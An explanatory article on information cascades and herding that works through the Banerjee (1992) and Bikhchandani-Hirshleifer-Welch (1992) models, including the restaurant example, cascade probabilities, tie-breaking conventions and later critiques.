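# Information cascades when each person's investment stands alone: the Banerjee and Bikhchandani-Hirshleifer-Welch models and why herding arises

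## What situation does the model describe?

In an information cascade, a person's best choice is the same whatever their own evidence indicates, because earlier people's choices outweigh it. Economists use the idea to explain how people who reason well and care only about choosing well can all make the same mistake. The idea took its standard form in two independent papers, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In both, people choose one after another. Each person has some private evidence and sees what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind those choices.

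Banerjee introduces the problem with a choice of restaurant. Two restaurants, A and B, stand next to each other, and 100 people arrive one at a time to pick one. They all start out believing there is a 51 percent chance that A is better and a 49 percent chance that B is. Each person also has one piece of evidence of her own, which favours A or B and may be wrong. Everyone's evidence is equally reliable. Suppose that 99 people have evidence for B, and the one person with evidence for A arrives first.

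The first diner goes to A, since the starting odds and her own evidence both favour it. The second diner has evidence for B, but she sees that the first diner chose A and infers that the first diner's evidence favoured A. The two pieces of evidence are equally good, so they cancel. That leaves the starting odds of 51 to 49 in favour of A, so the second diner goes to A. She would also have gone there if her own evidence had favoured A.

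The third diner therefore learns nothing from the second diner's choice, because the second diner would have chosen A in either case. She can infer one piece of evidence for A from the first diner's choice, and she has one of her own for B. The second diner was in the same position, and the third makes the same choice, as do the other 97. Everyone eats at A, although the combined evidence of all 100 people makes it practically certain that B is better. Even if each piece of evidence were right only 55 percent of the time, the combined odds in favour of B would be more than 300 million to one.

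Banerjee traces the problem to the second diner's decision, although nobody in the story reasons badly. If the second diner had always followed her own evidence, she would have gone to B, and the third diner would have known why. The third diner would then have counted one piece of evidence for A, one for B and her own for B, and gone to B, and everyone after her would have done the same. By joining the first diner, the second hides evidence that later people could have used, a harm that Banerjee calls the "herd externality". The slight tilt in the starting odds only breaks ties. With odds of exactly 50 to 50, the second diner would have been indifferent, and the model would need a rule for what indifferent people do.

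### The parts of the model

Bikhchandani and colleagues reduce the situation to a choice between adopting and rejecting an option. The option is either good, with a value of 1, or bad, with a value of 0. Which of these is true is called the *state*, and it is unknown. Before anyone acts, the two states are equally likely. Adopting has a *cost*, C, which is 1/2 in the basic version, and rejecting costs nothing and brings nothing. The same set-up covers a choice between two restaurants, because the value and the cost can stand for the differences between them.

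Each person receives one *private signal*, either H, which points to good, or L, which points to bad. The *signal accuracy*, p, is the probability that a signal points to the true state. If the option is good, a person gets H with probability p and L with probability 1 − p. If it is bad, the probabilities swap. Accuracy is above 1/2, since at 1/2 a signal would be no better than a coin toss. The signals are independent given the state, so if the option is good, one person drawing an L does not make the next person more likely to draw one. The signals of two diners who relied on the same newspaper review would not be independent, because a mistake in the review would mislead them both.

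People act in a fixed order that everyone knows, and nobody can wait to see what others do. Each person sees all the earlier actions but none of the earlier signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues chose this restriction as the case in which people learn least from one another, and they add that actions may be more credible than words. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, compares it with a world in which people can see earlier signals too. In that world the evidence keeps accumulating, so by the law of large numbers, people far enough down the line almost surely choose correctly.

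Another assumption is that everybody knows that everybody else is rational and knows how the situation is arranged. The second diner could infer what evidence the first diner had from the first diner's choice only because she knew how a rational person would choose in that position.

### Updating a belief by counting

Bayes' rule specifies how to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. In this model, applying it amounts to counting signals, and an example with a signal accuracy of 0.7 shows why.

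Suppose there are 200 options, 100 good and 100 bad, and someone draws one signal about each. The signal will be H for about 70 of the good options and 30 of the bad ones. About 70 of the 100 options with an H signal are therefore good, so a person who draws H should put the probability that her option is good at 0.7. By the same count, a person who draws L should put it at 0.3.

If each option receives two signals, an H followed by an L turns up for 21 of the 100 good options (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21) and 21 of the bad ones. Good and bad are again equally likely, so the H and the L cancel out. Two H signals turn up for 49 of the good options and 9 of the bad ones, so an option with two H signals is good with probability 49/58, or about 0.845.

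More generally, each H multiplies the odds that the option is good by p/(1 − p), and each L divides them by the same amount. Only the difference between the two numbers matters. Ten H signals and eight L signals justify a belief of 0.845, just as two H signals do on their own. The *net count*, k, is the number of H signals that people can infer from past actions minus the number of L signals. Cong and Xiao (2023), in *Information Cascades and Threshold Implementation*, give the resulting belief as a formula, which in the notation used here is

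$$\Pr(\text{good} \mid k) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With p = 0.7, a net count of 0, 1 or 2 gives a belief of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.845. The belief at a negative count is one minus the belief at the matching positive count, so −1 gives 0.3 and −2 gives 0.155.

The *social belief* is the probability that a person would reach from all earlier actions, without a signal of her own. The next person in line starts from the social belief and adds her own signal, which moves the count up or down by one. An action changes the social belief only if the person would have, or might have, acted differently on the opposite signal. Otherwise the action carries no information, however many people repeat it.

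In the restaurant example, suppose again that each diner's evidence is right 70 percent of the time. The social belief that A is better starts at 0.51, rises to about 0.71 when the first diner chooses A, and stays there for everyone who follows. A later diner with evidence for B combines it with the social belief, ends up at 0.51, and still chooses A. So 99 of the 100 people in restaurant A think it only slightly more likely than not that they have picked the better place, though the full room might suggest to a stranger that they are very confident.

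### Cascades and herds

A person is in an information cascade when her best action does not depend on her private signal. Take p = 0.7, a cost of 0.5 and a net count of 2, so that the social belief is 0.845. An L signal would lower the person's belief to 0.7, and an H signal would raise it to about 0.93. Either way the option is worth more to her, on average, than the 0.5 it costs, so she adopts. This is an *up cascade*. At a net count of −2 even an H signal lifts her belief only to 0.3, and she rejects whatever she has privately learned, which is a *down cascade*. (How actions bring the count to such a point is the subject of the next section.)

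In this basic model, a cascade never ends once it begins. The action of someone in a cascade reveals nothing about her signal, so the next person starts with the same social belief. His signal is no more accurate than hers, so it cannot outweigh that belief either. He is therefore in the cascade too, and the same reasoning applies to everyone after him.

A *herd* is a run in which everyone from some point on acts alike. It differs from a cascade, though writers often use the two terms as synonyms. A record of what people did is enough to identify a herd, but identifying a cascade requires knowing what a person would have done with a different signal, which no record of actions contains.

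Herds and cascades can each occur without the other. Suppose that every so often a diner arrives with nearly conclusive evidence, perhaps because she has worked in both kitchens. Then no queue outside A is long enough to make every possible signal irrelevant, so there is no cascade. But such evidence against the better restaurant is so rare that from some point on no diner arrives with it, and all the later diners go to the same place. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, separated the two ideas formally and found that cascades might never arise even where herds must. A cascade can also occur without a herd. Suppose A becomes so crowded that the next diner prefers B whatever her evidence. She is in a cascade because her choice does not depend on her signal, but she breaks the run. This cannot happen in the basic model, which has no crowding, so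 a cascade there always produces a herd.

The founding papers' terminology can mislead. Banerjee uses "herd behavior" to mean that people do what others are doing even when their private information suggests something quite different, which is close to the definition of a cascade. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues judge the two terms to have essentially the same meaning, but use "information cascade" because economists use "herding" in several other ways.

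### Each investment stands alone

Both models assume that an adopter's payoff depends only on her own action and the state. She pays C and receives 1 if the option is good or 0 if it is bad, however many others adopt. Her expected gain from adopting is therefore the probability she assigns to the option being good, minus C, and she adopts when that probability is above C. The classic case has *a single required investment* in the sense that each person's investment can go ahead without anyone else's. Cong and Xiao treat it as the special case T = 1 of a wider model, where T is the number of supporters a project needs before anyone pays or receives anything.

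The phrase is compatible with any number of adoptions. All 100 diners can eat at A, and each pays for her own meal and enjoys or regrets it. In the general model, people go on choosing after an adoption, and cascades can run toward either adoption or rejection. Bikhchandani and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers submit a paper to one journal after another until one accepts it. A referee who hears that another journal has rejected the paper has some reason to reject it too, and a second rejection adds to that reason. Because the first acceptance ends the search, only a cascade of rejections can arise.

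Each person's payoff doesn't depend on what others choose, so nobody gains by influencing the people who come later. A diner has no reason to go to B just to show others her evidence, and no reason to mislead them. Banerjee therefore describes the situation as having "no strategic elements". The model can be solved one person at a time, starting with the first, by working out only what each person should believe. This changes when a project needs several supporters, because an early supporter then has a stake in what later people conclude from her action.

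The assumption also excludes most of the familiar reasons for conformity. Bikhchandani and colleagues list punishment of people who deviate, a preference for doing as others do, and benefits that grow with the number of users, as with driving on the same side of the road. Banerjee adds the case of managers who copy one another because their rewards depend on convincing an employer that they are right. He does not deny that these forces exist, but he claims that much herding needs none of them. A model that leaves them out can test that claim, because if people in it still act alike, the only possible cause is what they infer from one another.

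### Where the models came from

The idea was in circulation by 1989. In September of that year Ivo Welch had a working paper called "Sequential Sales, Path Dependence, and Cascades". The 1992 article he wrote with Sushil Bikhchandani and David Hirshleifer, then his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, acknowledges incorporating parts of it. Welch (1992), in *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades*, applied the idea to companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Investors approached late can see whether earlier ones bought, and may rationally ignore their own information. Offerings then succeed or fail quickly, and a company may set a low price to be sure of avoiding failure. Abhijit Banerjee, at Princeton, also had a working paper in 1989, "Herd Behavior and the Rewards for Originality". His published article followed in August 1992. It includes the restaurant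 example, which he credits to an anonymous referee, but its formal model is different, with a continuous range of options of which exactly one is right. The article by Bikhchandani and colleagues appeared two months later. They cited Banerjee's work as independent and saw their own distinctive contribution as showing that cascades are fragile, because a small amount of new information can overturn them.

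## How does a cascade start when people can only adopt or reject?

In the basic model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, two people who act alike can determine what everyone after them does. Adopting costs 1/2, so a person adopts if she thinks the option is more likely good than bad, and rejects if she thinks the opposite. If the two seem equally likely, she is indifferent, and in the 1992 article she tosses a fair coin. Everyone knows that indifferent people do this, but later people see only what she did, not whether she tossed a coin.

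### The first three people

In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues name the first people in the line Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann has only her own signal, so she adopts if it is H and rejects if it is L. Anyone who sees her action can infer her signal.

Suppose Ann adopts. Bob infers that she drew an H. If he also drew an H, he adopts. If he drew an L, the two signals cancel, his belief returns to 1/2, and he tosses the coin. So if Bob rejects, he must have drawn an L, because he would never reject with an H. If he adopts, he may have drawn an H, or he may have drawn an L and adopted because of the coin toss.

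Carol has to allow for this ambiguity. If the option is good, Bob follows Ann's adoption with probability p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2. If it is bad, he does so with probability (1 − p) + p/2 = (2 − p)/2. With p = 0.7, these are 0.85 and 0.65. Bob's adoption is some evidence that the option is good, but much weaker than an H signal, which has probability 0.7 if the option is good and 0.3 if it is bad.

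Weak as it is, Bob's adoption is enough to decide what Carol does. Say that Ann and Bob both adopted and Carol draws an L. Her L cancels Ann's H, and only Bob's adoption is left to tip the balance:

$$\Pr(\text{good} \mid \text{two adoptions, then L}) = \frac{1+p}{(1+p)+(2-p)} = \frac{1+p}{3}.$$

With p = 0.7 this is 0.567, so Carol adopts against her own signal. If she had drawn an H, her belief would have been about 0.88 and she would also have adopted. Because (1 + p)/3 is above 1/2 whenever p is, the same happens at any signal accuracy above 1/2. Carol is in an up cascade, and so are Dan, who comes next, and everyone after him. If Ann and Bob both reject, a down cascade starts in the same way, with H and L exchanged.

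If Ann instead adopts and Bob rejects, Carol can work out that Ann's signal was H and Bob's was L. The two signals cancel, leaving Carol with a social belief of 1/2 and only her own signal to guide her. The process starts again, with Carol in Ann's place and Dan in Bob's. The same happens if Ann rejects and Bob adopts.

### Why only the lead matters

Since opposite actions within a pair cancel, a person does not need to know the whole history. She needs only the *lead*, which is the number of adoptions so far minus the number of rejections. It determines what she does with each signal:

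| Lead when a person's turn comes | Her action with an H | Her action with an L |
|---|---|---|
| +2 or more | adopts | adopts |
| +1 | adopts | tosses a coin |
| 0 | adopts | rejects |
| −1 | tosses a coin | rejects |
| −2 or less | rejects | rejects |

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that knowing the number of adoptions minus rejections would serve people as well as knowing the full record of who did what. A newcomer who sees only that adoptions lead by one can infer that all the earlier pairs cancelled out and that the last person drew an H.

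The lead follows a random walk, starting at 0 and moving up or down by one with each person. If the option is good, the lead rises from 0 with probability p. From +1 it rises with probability (1 + p)/2, because an indifferent person may also add to it. From −1 it rises with probability only p/2, because that takes both an H and a favourable toss. Learning stops at +2 or −2. Ohio State University lecture notes on the article, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, compare this to deuce in tennis, where play continues until one player is two points ahead. The game could last forever, but the probability of that is zero.

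Once a cascade has begun, the lead keeps growing while the evidence behind it stays the same. At p = 0.7, the social belief is 0.753 whether adoptions are 2 ahead or 1,000 ahead. A net count of 2 inferred signals would justify a belief of 0.845, but a lead of 2 adoptions is weaker evidence because the second person may have adopted on a coin toss.

### How often is the crowd right?

Take the case in which the option is good, so that an up cascade is the correct one. Ann and Bob can draw four combinations of signals:

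| Ann's signal, Bob's signal | Probability | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| H, H | p² | both adopt |
| H, L | p(1 − p) | both adopt, or Ann adopts and Bob rejects, with equal chances |
| L, H | p(1 − p) | both reject, or Ann rejects and Bob adopts, with equal chances |
| L, L | (1 − p)² | both reject |

An up cascade begins after every H, H and after half of the H, L cases. A down cascade begins after every L, L and after half of the L, H cases. Otherwise there is no cascade yet. Adding up the cases gives

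$$\Pr(\text{up}) = p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p) = \frac{p(p+1)}{2},$$

$$\Pr(\text{no cascade}) = p(1-p),$$

$$\Pr(\text{down}) = (1-p)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p) = \frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2}.$$

With p = 0.7, the probability of an up cascade after two people is 0.595, that of a down cascade is 0.195, and that of no cascade is 0.21. In the last case Carol and Dan start again with the same chances. The probability that they are the pair who set off an up cascade is 0.21 × 0.595, or about 0.125. For the pair after them it is 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.595, or about 0.026. Each further pair contributes p(1 − p) times as much as the pair before, so the contributions form a geometric series with the sum

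$$\Pr(\text{correct cascade}) = \frac{p(p+1)/2}{1-p(1-p)} = \frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}.$$

At p = 0.7 the sum is 0.753, so the crowd ends up in the wrong cascade with probability 0.247. If the option is bad, the same calculation with adopting and rejecting swapped gives the same chance of being right. The social belief at a lead of 2 is also 0.753 because it is the probability, judged from people's actions alone, that the option is good when an up cascade has just started. About 753 of every 1,000 up cascades are therefore right.

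A person who chose alone would be right with probability 0.7, and seeing other people's actions raises that by only about 0.053. If 100 people pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues measure the crowd's gain as a share of the possible improvement, which is the 0.3 between 0.7 and certainty. The crowd achieves about 18 percent of it.

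Bob gains nothing from seeing Ann's choice. When his signal agrees with hers, he does what he would have done anyway, and when it disagrees, he has an even chance of being right, so his overall chance is still p. Carol is the first to benefit. At p = 0.7, she is right with probability 0.742, and the fifth person in line is right with probability 0.751. The probability barely rises after that, however long the line is.

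The results for weaker and stronger signals are as follows, again for a good option.

| Signal accuracy | Up cascade after two people | No cascade after two | Down cascade after two | Correct in the end | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.480 | 0.240 | 0.280 | 0.632 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 0.595 | 0.210 | 0.195 | 0.753 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.090 | 0.055 | 0.940 | 40% |

The share of the possible gain simplifies to p(2p − 1)/[2(1 − p + p²)]. It is close to zero when signals are little better than guesses and approaches one half as they become perfect. People who can see only actions therefore always achieve less than half of the improvement that visible signals would eventually bring.

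In their 1992 article, Bikhchandani and colleagues call the probability of a wrong cascade "remarkably high" even for very informative signals. When signals are 90 percent accurate, the probability is 6 percent, which is lower than the 10 percent error rate of a person deciding alone. It is high only compared with the error rate the group could achieve by pooling its signals. A majority vote based on just three people's signals would be wrong less than 3 percent of the time.

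### Why weak signals do not delay a cascade

One might expect people with poor information to take a long time to settle on an action. In fact they settle almost as quickly as well-informed people. The probability that a pair does not start a cascade is p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. After an even number of people, n, the chance that there is still no cascade is

$$[p(1-p)]^{n/2}.$$

Even when p is barely above 1/2, this comes to about (1/4)⁵ after ten people, or just under 0.1 percent.

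A cascade needs two people to act alike, which can happen even when they know little. If the signals were pure noise, Ann's and Bob's would still agree half of the time, and when they disagreed, the coin would make Bob follow Ann in half of those cases. The first pair would therefore start a cascade with probability 3/4. More accurate signals agree more often, so cascades start slightly sooner. If p is the signals' accuracy, an average of 2/(1 − p + p²) people choose before a cascade starts, which is about 2.7 people for very weak signals, 2.5 at an accuracy of 0.7 and 2.2 at 0.9.

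When signals are weak, then, the crowd starts to herd early and on almost no evidence. If each signal is right with probability 0.51, a line of 10,000 people who see only one another's actions ends up in the correct cascade with probability 0.513, hardly better than a coin toss. A majority vote over 10,000 such signals would be right about 98 percent of the time.

### Why the order of signals matters

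Suppose the first four people draw H, H, L and L, in that order. Ann and Bob adopt, Carol and Dan adopt despite their signals, and everyone after them adopts too. If the same four signals arrive as L, L, H, H, everyone rejects. If people could see signals as well as actions, the fifth person would see two of each signal in both cases and would follow her own. Because she sees only actions, her choice and the choices of everyone after her depend on the order in which the signals arrived. Economists call this *path dependence*, meaning that where a process ends up depends on the order of early events as well as on the underlying facts.

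The imbalance can be far greater than in this example. Two H signals followed by 98 L signals still lead all 100 people to adopt. If people could see earlier signals, the first few L signals would have cancelled the two H signals, and the rest would have led people to reject. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that until a cascade begins, people do just as well seeing only actions as seeing signals. The whole loss comes afterwards, when actions no longer reveal new signals.

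The coin adds a second source of chance. If Ann draws an H and Bob an L, their signals cancel. But if Bob's coin lands on adopt, later people see two adoptions and a cascade begins. At p = 0.7, about 27 percent of all cascades begin with signals that cancel. Those cascades are right only half of the time, while the ones that begin with two matching signals are right 84.5 percent of the time. The overall figure of 75.3 percent is the average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs.

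### What if indifferent people do not toss a coin?

The coin toss is a convention, and the numbers depend on it. Suppose indifferent people follow their own signals instead. Bob's action now reveals his signal, so two adoptions in a row mean two H signals. If Carol then draws an L, her signal cancels one H and leaves her with a belief of p, so she still adopts. A lead of +2 or −2 starts a cascade as before, but a cascade can no longer begin when the signals so far cancel out.

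*Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions* (2024), a paper on communities that wrongly give up on an ambitious option, uses this rule and works out the result as a random walk. If the option is good, each step before a cascade is upward with probability p and downward with probability 1 − p, wherever the lead stands. Let X be the probability of reaching +2 before −2 from a lead of 0. From there, two upward steps have probability p² and bring the walk to +2. One step each way, in either order, has probability 2p(1 − p) and brings it back to 0. So

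$$X = p^2 + 2p(1-p)X, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad X = \frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

If people follow their own signals when indifferent, instead of tossing a coin, the probability that the crowd is right rises from 0.753 to 0.845 at p = 0.7. It rises from 0.632 to 0.692 at p = 0.6, and from 0.940 to 0.988 at p = 0.9. People therefore no longer always achieve less than half of the possible gain. With signals of accuracy 0.9, they achieve 88 percent of it.

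Because Bob is indifferent, following his signal leaves him no better or worse off, but it makes his action more informative for everyone behind him. *How Fragile Are Information Cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2020) describes a classroom version in which students draw a ball from an urn and guess its majority colour. The urn holds two balls of one colour and one of the other, so a draw matches the majority with probability 2/3. If indifferent students announce the colour they drew, the class settles on the right answer 80 percent of the time. If they toss a coin instead, it does so about 71 percent of the time.

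The better result takes slightly longer to reach, because a pair now fails to start a cascade whenever its signals differ. With very weak signals, that happens half the time, so the chance that no cascade has started is about 3 percent after ten people and below 0.1 percent after twenty. *Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions* gives the average wait as 2/(1 − 2p + 2p²) people, which is still under four. In its simulations with 10, 100 and 1,000 people, group size made very little difference to how often the group ended up right.

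An indifferent person could instead copy the previous person, a rule listed in *IC*, Welch's (2023) slides for a doctoral course. Bob then always does what Ann did, and so does everyone else. The crowd is right with probability p, so nobody gains from watching the others. In the more general part of their 1992 article, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that indifferent people always adopt. Ann's adoption alone is then enough to start an up cascade, while a down cascade still needs two rejections in a row. At p = 0.7 the crowd adopts a good option with probability 0.886 but rejects a bad one with probability only 0.620. The average is 0.753, the same as with the coin toss, but wrong adoptions are now more common than wrong rejections.

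Koessler and Ziegelmeyer (2000), in *Tie-breaking Rules and Informational Cascades*, object that the result in this specific model "heavily depends" on the convention for ties. They show that relaxing the convention allows other equilibria, in which cascades need not appear. Suppose, for example, that indifferent people copy the previous person. The second adoption then carries no information, nor does any later one, so the social belief stays at p. Everyone who draws an L is therefore exactly indifferent, just as Bob was. The run of adoptions continues only because indifferent people copy, and any of them could break it without being worse off. Koessler and Ziegelmeyer also argue that experimenters should use other designs to test for cascades, since the model makes no firm prediction about someone who is indifferent.

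Their objection applies more to the exact numbers than to cascades themselves. Ties arise in this model because the cost is exactly 1/2 and all signals are equally accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues reply in their survey that slight changes to the set-up remove the ties and give similar results. With p = 0.7 and a cost of 0.49, for example, nobody is ever indifferent. Someone who knows of one H and one L values the option at 0.5 and adopts. The behaviour is then the same as under the rule that indifferent people always adopt, and a cascade still begins eventually with probability 1.

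## How does Banerjee's model produce herding among many options?

The formal model in Banerjee's 1992 article replaces the two restaurants with infinitely many options. Each option is a number between 0 and 1, and exactly one is right. Everyone who picks it receives the same prize, however many others pick it too, and everyone else receives nothing, even if they come very close. At the start, the right option is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

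As before, people choose one after another and see all earlier choices. Each person receives a private signal with probability α, which points to a single option. That option is the right one with probability β and otherwise a random point on the line. (β differs from the signal accuracy p of the two-action model, where a wrong signal points to the opposite answer.) People know whether they have a signal but not whether it is right, and they cannot see whether anyone else had one.

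Wrong signals are random points on a continuous line, so the probability that two of them match is zero. If two people independently receive the same signal, it must therefore be correct.

### The three conventions for ties

Ties are common in this model, and Banerjee breaks them with three assumptions. He says he chose each one to minimise the possibility of herding, which makes it harder to dismiss the herding that still occurs as a product of those assumptions.

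Assumption A is that a person without a signal picks 0 if nobody before her has picked anything else. If she guessed at random instead, later people might think she had a signal. When she picks 0, they can infer that she has none, unless 0 is the right option, which has probability zero. Any other number would work as well, as long as everyone knew which one it was.

Under Assumption B, a person who is indifferent between her own signal and someone else's choice follows her own signal. Banerjee notes that if indifferent people copied instead, almost everybody could follow either the first person or the first one to deviate.

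Under Assumption C, a person who is indifferent between several earlier choices picks the one with the highest number. This helps later people recognise the right option, as an example below shows.

### The first four people

The first four people are again Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan. Ann picks the option her signal indicates, or 0 if she has no signal. If she picks 0, Bob is in the same position she was in, so we assume she has a signal and picks 0.7. If Bob has no signal, he copies her, because 0.7 may be right and a random guess has no chance of being right. If Bob's signal indicates a different option, his signal is exactly as likely to be right as Ann's, so by Assumption B he follows his own.

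Now suppose that Ann and Bob have both picked 0.7 and Carol's signal points to 0.4. By Banerjee's Lemma 1, Carol should also pick 0.7. She knows that Ann had a signal, because otherwise Ann would have picked 0. Ann's signal and Carol's are equally reliable, so Bob's choice breaks the tie. Bob may have had no signal and copied Ann, which is equally likely whether Ann was right or wrong. But he may also have had his own signal for 0.7, which is possible only if 0.7 is right. His choice is therefore evidence for 0.7, however slight.

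The odds that 0.7 is right, compared with 0.4, are

$$\frac{\Pr(0.7 \text{ is right})}{\Pr(0.4 \text{ is right})} = \frac{1-\alpha+\alpha\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

Here 1 − α is the probability that Bob had no signal, and αβ is the probability that he had a correct one. If α and β are both 0.5, the odds are 3 to 2 in favor of 0.7 over 0.4. Allowing for the possibility that neither is right, the probability is 3/7 that 0.7 is right, 2/7 that 0.4 is right, and 2/7 that the right option is one nobody has named. Carol gives up her own signal for 0.7 because it is her best option, even though it is more likely to be wrong than right.

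Carol's choice reveals nothing about her signal, so Dan joins too, as does everyone after him.

A herd can also form after people disagree. Suppose that Ann's signal is 0.3, Bob's is 0.7 and Carol has none. Ann and Bob follow their own signals. Carol is indifferent between their choices, so she picks 0.7, the higher number, by Assumption C. If Dan's signal is 0.5, he joins Bob and Carol for the same reason that Carol joined Ann and Bob in the first example. Carol might have had a signal for 0.7, which makes 0.7 more likely than 0.5 to be right.

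But if Dan's signal is 0.3, he knows that he and Ann are both right, so he picks 0.3 even though two people have picked 0.7. The next person, Eve, sees two picks of each number. Someone without a signal would have chosen 0.7, so Eve can tell that the second pick of 0.3 came from a matching signal. She and everyone after her pick 0.3.

A person whose signal matches an earlier choice therefore always follows it. For everyone else, the equilibrium rule is as follows:

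| Earlier choices, apart from 0 | A person without a signal picks | A person with a signal that matches no earlier choice picks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | the option her signal names |
| One or more options, each picked once | the highest of them | the option her signal names |
| One option picked more than once | that option | that option |
| Two options picked more than once | the lower of the two | the lower of the two |

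People need to know only how many others picked each option, not the order in which they chose. Banerjee points out that this fits choosing a restaurant, where a newcomer can see how full each one is but not who came first.

The rule is the same for every place in the line and for all values of α and β between 0 and 1. Allsopp and Hey (1999), in *Two Experiments to Test a Model of Herd Behaviour*, show that this depends on Assumption A. Without it, Ann would guess if she had no signal, so Carol could not be sure that Ann's choice rested on any evidence. Carol's best choice would then depend on α and β. If both are 0.5, her own signal is twice as likely to be right as the option Ann and Bob picked, so she follows her signal. If both are 0.75, their option is about 1.4 times as likely to be right as hers, so she chooses theirs.

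Allsopp and Hey's simulations nevertheless support Banerjee's claim that the assumption reduces herding, at least on wrong options. For groups of seven people with both probabilities at 0.25, the predicted share of groups that herd on a wrong option rises from 66 percent with the assumption to 80 percent without it. With both at 0.75, it rises from 8 to 13 percent. The share rises because guesses also attract followers, and a guess is almost certain to be wrong.

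### How often does nobody find the right option?

If two people have already picked a wrong option, a person with the first correct signal joins them, and nobody else ever learns what she knew. To find out how often this happens, we can start with the first person who has a signal, because everyone before her picks 0 and can be ignored. She picks the right option with probability β and a wrong one with probability 1 − β. Let Q be the probability that, after she picks a wrong option, nobody ever picks the right one.

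One of three things happens next. With probability 1 − α, the next person has no signal and picks the highest number so far. A wrong option now has two picks, a herd begins, and the right option will never come to light. With probability α(1 − β), the next person has another wrong signal and follows it. That adds one more wrong option to the record but otherwise leaves the situation as it was. With probability αβ, the next person has a correct signal and follows it, so someone has found the right option. Therefore

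$$Q = (1-\alpha) + \alpha(1-\beta)Q, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad Q = \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha(1-\beta)}.$$

Multiplying by the probability that the first signal is wrong gives Banerjee's result for a population of any size, provided that it is large enough for a herd to form:

$$\Pr(\text{nobody finds it}) = \frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}{1-\alpha(1-\beta)}.$$

If α and β are both 0.5, this probability is 0.25/0.75, or one third. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, so that half of the people have signals but only one signal in five is right, it is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. As β approaches zero, the probability approaches one.

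If someone does pick the right option, a long enough line of people will settle on it. The crowd may gather at a wrong option first, but eventually a person arrives whose signal matches the right one. The formula therefore also gives the probability that the crowd stays wrong forever.

Suppose that people choose without seeing one another's choices. Each person finds the right option with probability αβ, which is 0.1 in the second example. Out of 100 people, about ten should find it, and the chance that nobody does is less than 3 in 100,000, compared with two thirds when people can see one another's choices.

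Banerjee uses this contrast to show how much information herding destroys, but watching others can still help the average person. In the same example, a person far down a long line is right with probability one third if she can see the others' choices and one tenth if she cannot. Watching helps because she may have no signal of her own. The loss is relative to what the group could achieve by pooling its signals. If the 100 people could see one another's signals, any two that matched would identify the right option, and the probability of at least two matching is about 99.97 percent.

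People without signals contribute heavily to the failure. Because wrong signals never match, only someone without a signal can be the second person to pick a wrong option. If nearly everyone has a signal, people keep following their own until two of them agree, and the probability of failure is close to zero. If hardly anyone has a signal, the first person who has one is almost certain to be followed by someone who has none and copies her. The crowd is then right with a probability of about β, the same as that one person's signal.

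### Why does a continuous choice not prevent herding?

In the two-action model, people lose information partly because they can only adopt or reject, so someone who is barely persuaded acts just like someone who is almost certain. In Banerjee's model, people can pick any number between 0 and 1, so their choices could in principle reveal much more.

Choices in Banerjee's model usually don't reveal small differences in belief, because a near miss pays nothing. Suppose Carol thinks 0.7 is the most likely option but gives some weight to her own signal for 0.4. If coming close paid something, she might pick 0.6, and Dan could work out from this how her signal differed from the earlier ones. In this model, picking 0.6 would leave her with no chance of being right. She has to pick an option that someone's signal may have indicated, so a small change in her belief usually doesn't change her choice.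 The continuous line therefore works much like a long list of separate options.

Banerjee contrasts this with a problem in which people learn successfully. Each person sees one random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose spread is known but whose mean is not. She then guesses the mean, and her penalty is the square of her error. Suppose people start with practically no idea of the mean. Ann draws 10 and guesses 10. Bob draws 14 and guesses 12, the average of his draw and hers. Carol can work out that Bob drew 14, because only that number averages with 10 to make 12. If she draws 6, she averages all three draws and guesses 10. Each guess reveals the guesser's draw, so later people can use every earlier draw, and the guesses converge on the true mean.

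A choice with this property is called a *sufficient statistic* for the information behind it, meaning that later people would learn nothing more of use by seeing that information. Banerjee attributes the different outcomes of the two problems to this property and conjectures that choices will typically have it when payoffs are continuous and the range of choices is as rich as the range of signals. In *Inferring beliefs from actions*, Arieli and Mueller-Frank (2017) later proved a result along these lines, showing that for almost all continuous payoffs, in a precise mathematical sense, a person's best action reveals her belief if and only if no available action is isolated from the others.

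Critics have treated the all-or-nothing prize as a weakness. Huck and Oechssler (1997), in *Informational Cascades with Continuous Action Spaces*, and Vives (2009), in the textbook chapter *Learning from others and herding*, both call the payoffs "degenerate". Vives adds that if people earn more for coming closer to the best choice, their actions reveal all their information and the crowd eventually finds the best choice.

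But Huck and Oechssler construct an example in which cascades occur even though choices are continuous and payoffs are smooth. The options lie on a circle, and the penalty is the square of the distance to the best one. Two unequal arcs make up the circle, and a signal indicates, with some chance of error, which arc contains the best option. Whatever a person believes, her best choice is the midpoint of one of the two arcs, unless she is exactly indifferent. She therefore has only two actions in effect, and people soon begin to ignore their signals. The example depends on having only two arcs and two signals, since three of each would prevent cascades. More generally, as Ali (2018) explains in *On the role of responsiveness in rational herds*, whether cascades can occur depends on whether the best action shifts with every change of belief.

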